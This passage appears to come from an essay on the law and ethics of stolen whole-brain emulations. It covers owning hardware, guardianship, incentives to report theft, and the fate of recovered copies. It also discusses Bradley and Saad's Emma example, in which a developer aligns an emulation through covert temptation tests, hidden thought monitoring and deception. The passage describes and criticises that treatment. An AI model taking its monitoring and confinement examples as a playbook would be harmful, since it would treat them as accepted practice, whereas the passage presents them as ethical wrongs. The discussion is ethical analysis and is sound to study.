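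Self-ownership could extend to the hardware an emulation runs on. In a passage Chomanski quotes, Sandberg suggests giving emulations legal protection for, or ownership of, that hardware, since it is "in a sense their physical bodies". A host could then no longer switch off a lawful emulation at will. Taken literally, the rule would also give the thief's computers to the stolen copies. That would be a fitting penalty if the thief owned the computers, but if he had rented them, an innocent cloud company would lose its servers.

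An emulation that owned itself might be free to sell copies of itself. Bostrom and Shulman think the law might have to limit individual AIs' freedom to sell the valuable intellectual property they contain, because otherwise nobody would invest in developing them. Theft is another reason for a restriction, because a thief could keep rewinding a stolen copy until it signed whatever he wanted. To address this, courts could ignore any consent that an emulation gave on an unlicensed machine.

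### Guardians, lawsuits and reports of theft

Emulated animals can't hire a protector, so Chomanski proposes instead letting outsiders sue and keep part of the damages. He recognizes that this would also give outsiders a reason to want abuse to happen, and suggests that the laboratories' liability insurers could guard against this, presumably by investigating suspicious claims.

Copying makes the bad incentive worse. If a finder received $3,000 for every abused mouse, someone could make 1,000 copies of one mouse, mistreat them and collect $3 million for "discovering" them. It would be safer to reward people for each theft they uncovered, however many copies it involved.

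There may also be nobody to sue, because the thief is anonymous, bankrupt or abroad. The law could instead make the holder who lost the copy pay. Suppose the damages for a theft are $10 million. A holder with a 1% yearly risk of theft would pay an average of $100,000 a year, and one with a 0.1% risk would pay $10,000. Insurers would charge accordingly, so cutting the risk from 1% to 0.1% would save the holder about $90,000 a year. A sanctuary with poor security might be unable to get insurance, which would warn the regulator.

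New Zealand's Whanganui River, which became a legal person in 2017, is a model for guardianship. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* describes the guardians' duties as part of a relationship between the river and the Māori, whose identity is tied to the river. Alexander and colleagues argue that in such cases the legal person is strictly an organization with rights and duties concerning the river, not the river itself. A similar organization could have duties towards every copy of a particular mouse, including unauthorized copies. Those duties would continue after a theft, whereas the duties of a guardian appointed for one file on one machine might not.

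Protections that the host itself provides are easier to arrange but less useful after a theft, because a thief wouldn't provide them. Bostrom and Shulman propose that the largest AI organizations each appoint someone to represent the interests of digital minds, and give that person more resources and independence over time. A licensed host could do the same for its emulations.

Guardians and police can't help until they know about the theft. European Union law already requires organizations to report most breaches of personal data to a regulator, within 72 hours if possible. Even that could be too slow for emulations. A prompt report would let the owner's system stop sending decryption keys to suspicious machines, and let other holders repair the same flaw. If the stolen emulation was of a finance minister, the ministry could change the secrets the emulation knew before a spy used them.

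A licensed holder of emulated minds has a reason to conceal a theft, because it might lose money and its licence if it reported one. Suppose reporting would cost the holder $2 million, and the authorities have a 20% chance of discovering a theft it conceals. The penalty for concealment would then have to exceed $10 million for reporting to be cheaper on average. The law could also make reporting less damaging, for instance by letting a holder that reported within a day keep its licence while it fixed the problem.

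### What to do with a recovered copy

Suppose the police recover three stolen copies of an emulated translator. The translator herself is still living safely with her host. The thief never ran the first copy. He ran the second for a day and the third for two years, during which she learned another trade and made friends among the other captives. The host asks for all three back so that it can delete them and restore things to how they were before the theft.

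Deleting the first copy seems harmless, since it has had no experiences of its own and the host has an identical snapshot. The third copy is now a different person from the translator. Bostrom and Shulman's principle of equal moral status applies regardless of how a being came into existence, so the crime that produced her is no reason to treat her life as worth less. Sandberg, quoted by BioEdge, argues that if we may not pull the plug on a biological human, we may not pull it on the equivalent emulation.

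It is harder to decide whether deleting the second copy is acceptable. BioEdge raises the question of whether an emulated being is dead if identical copies survive. If the translator lives on, deleting the second copy destroys only a day's memories. Some people would regard that as no worse than forgetting an evening, but the copy might see it as her death. Nobody has settled which view is right, so it would be safer to ask her, and to treat her as a separate person if she wanted to continue.

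If nobody can afford to run the copies, storing them is better than deleting them. Bostrom and Shulman recommend preserving the final state of the most advanced AI systems, and think it may be reasonable to spend about 0.1% of the running budget on this. If 10,000 recovered copies cost $10 a year each to run, the storage budget would be $100 a year instead of $100,000. The authorities should encrypt the stored copies and restart them as soon as they can, because a copy stored for 50 years might find everyone she knew gone.

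A thief may have changed the copy, perhaps to make her enjoy serving him. Authorities could restore her from an older snapshot, but this would erase the person she had become, while doing nothing would leave her as the thief had designed her. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that a mind's earlier saved state could approve or veto later changes. A court could run a snapshot from before the theft and ask what she thinks, but that would create another copy with her own claim to go on living. The lawful translator could give an opinion instead, though she might want a rival for her name and savings gone.

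Existing law doesn't clearly settle those either. In the Live Science article, Sandberg asks whether a contract binds both copies, what happens to a marriage, and whether every copy is guilty of what the person did before the copying. Bostrom and Shulman think that closely related copies might share some rights and responsibilities. One workable rule would leave existing property and contracts with the translator, and give the recovered copy a new legal identity and some money from the damages.

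Voting would need a special rule. Bostrom and Shulman accept that the law might limit the political power of illegally mass-produced copies, even if they had equal moral status, because otherwise people would have a reason to make them. For example, a party could win an election by illegally copying one of its supporters a million times. The copies might share one vote but would keep their other rights.

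Some recovered copies would need care for as long as they ran. Sandberg warns of large numbers of damaged emulation "patients" who use a lot of resources and have no realistic hope of a cure. The money for their care should come first from the thief's assets and the careless holder's insurance, but the public would probably have to pay the rest.

### Emma and the wrongs of safekeeping

Making an emulation safe for humans can involve mistreating it. Bradley and Saad argue this in *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) with the example of Emma, an imaginary emulation that a company called OpenMind builds in 2080 from scans of thousands of volunteers. To align her goals with human values, OpenMind secretly places her in virtual situations that tempt her to misbehave. When she does, it erases her memory, adjusts her brain and tests her again. By the time she goes on sale, she and her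 copies have lived through more than ten billion subjective years.

Bradley and Saad list ten wrongs that OpenMind plausibly commits. Strict custody against theft could involve six of them.

| Wrong | What happens to Emma | What strict custody might involve |
|---|---|---|
| Confinement | OpenMind stops every attempt to leave | A sealed facility with no right to move |
| Surveillance | It monitors her thoughts, usually without her knowledge | Constant checks for signs of hacking |
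| Deception | It makes her think she has escaped | Staff posing as thieves to test her |
| Stunting | It limits her abilities | No access to her own code |
| Destruction | It deletes many copies | Deletion of spare or recovered copies |
| Disenfranchisement | It gives her no vote, property or contracts | No say in the security rules |

The other four wrongs are wrongful creation, infliction of suffering, brainwashing and exploitation, which a custodian could avoid. But Bradley and Saad argue that a developer must avoid or justify every wrong on the list and show that there are no others, including harms that humans can't imagine. They conclude that developers should delay such systems until they can do this, though they don't claim that it is impossible. They also conclude that even a 1% chance that Emma has interests like a human's would make her treatment hard to justify.

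They also answer some obvious defences. Giving the emulation a large and beautiful virtual world doesn't excuse its custodian, because an innocent prisoner is wronged however much freedom there is inside the prison. Compensation doesn't erase a wrong either, and they quote Schwitzgebel's remark that having helped a colleague get a pay rise doesn't justify punching her in the nose. Engineering an emulation to consent is no better, because the emulation can't have consented to the engineering.

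The best reply is that custody can be for the emulation's own good. Bradley and Saad repeatedly object that OpenMind's treatment of Emma is "not primarily for her benefit". But guarding a child against kidnappers, or a witness who accepts police protection, is primarily for that person's benefit. If theft could lead to years of torment, a well-informed emulation might choose a good deal of security.

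This reply justifies only limited custody. A witness can refuse protection, and custody that mainly protects the owner's investment or a ministry's secrets is not for the emulation's benefit. Bradley and Saad also reject OpenMind's plea of self-defence, because OpenMind created the danger. A laboratory is in a similar position if it builds a mind it can't protect and then cites the danger of theft as a reason to lock the mind up.

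Letting an emulation choose its own host may not be enough. If it moved to a badly guarded host and a thief copied it, the copy would suffer for a decision that it remembered making but could no longer change. This is a good reason for the law to set minimum security standards for every host, even if some emulations would accept less, but not to stop emulations from moving between hosts that meet those standards.

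Good security also does not require isolation, because the custodian has to guard the computer rather than the emulation's conversations. In the earlier example, a thief needed 93 days to send out a 1,000-terabyte snapshot at one gigabit per second. If the host limited an emulation's outside connection to one megabit per second, enough for a simple video call, the same transfer would take about 250 years, or two and a half if the thief could compress the snapshot 100 times. A human emulation could talk to friends, vote and consult a lawyer while its files stayed where they were, though it might still give away secrets, as anyone with a telephone might.

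The limit wouldn't protect a fly's snapshot, which is much smaller, but an emulated animal doesn't need to communicate with the outside world. For a mouse, custody is more like living in a fenced sanctuary, and its guardian would have to provide a good environment inside.
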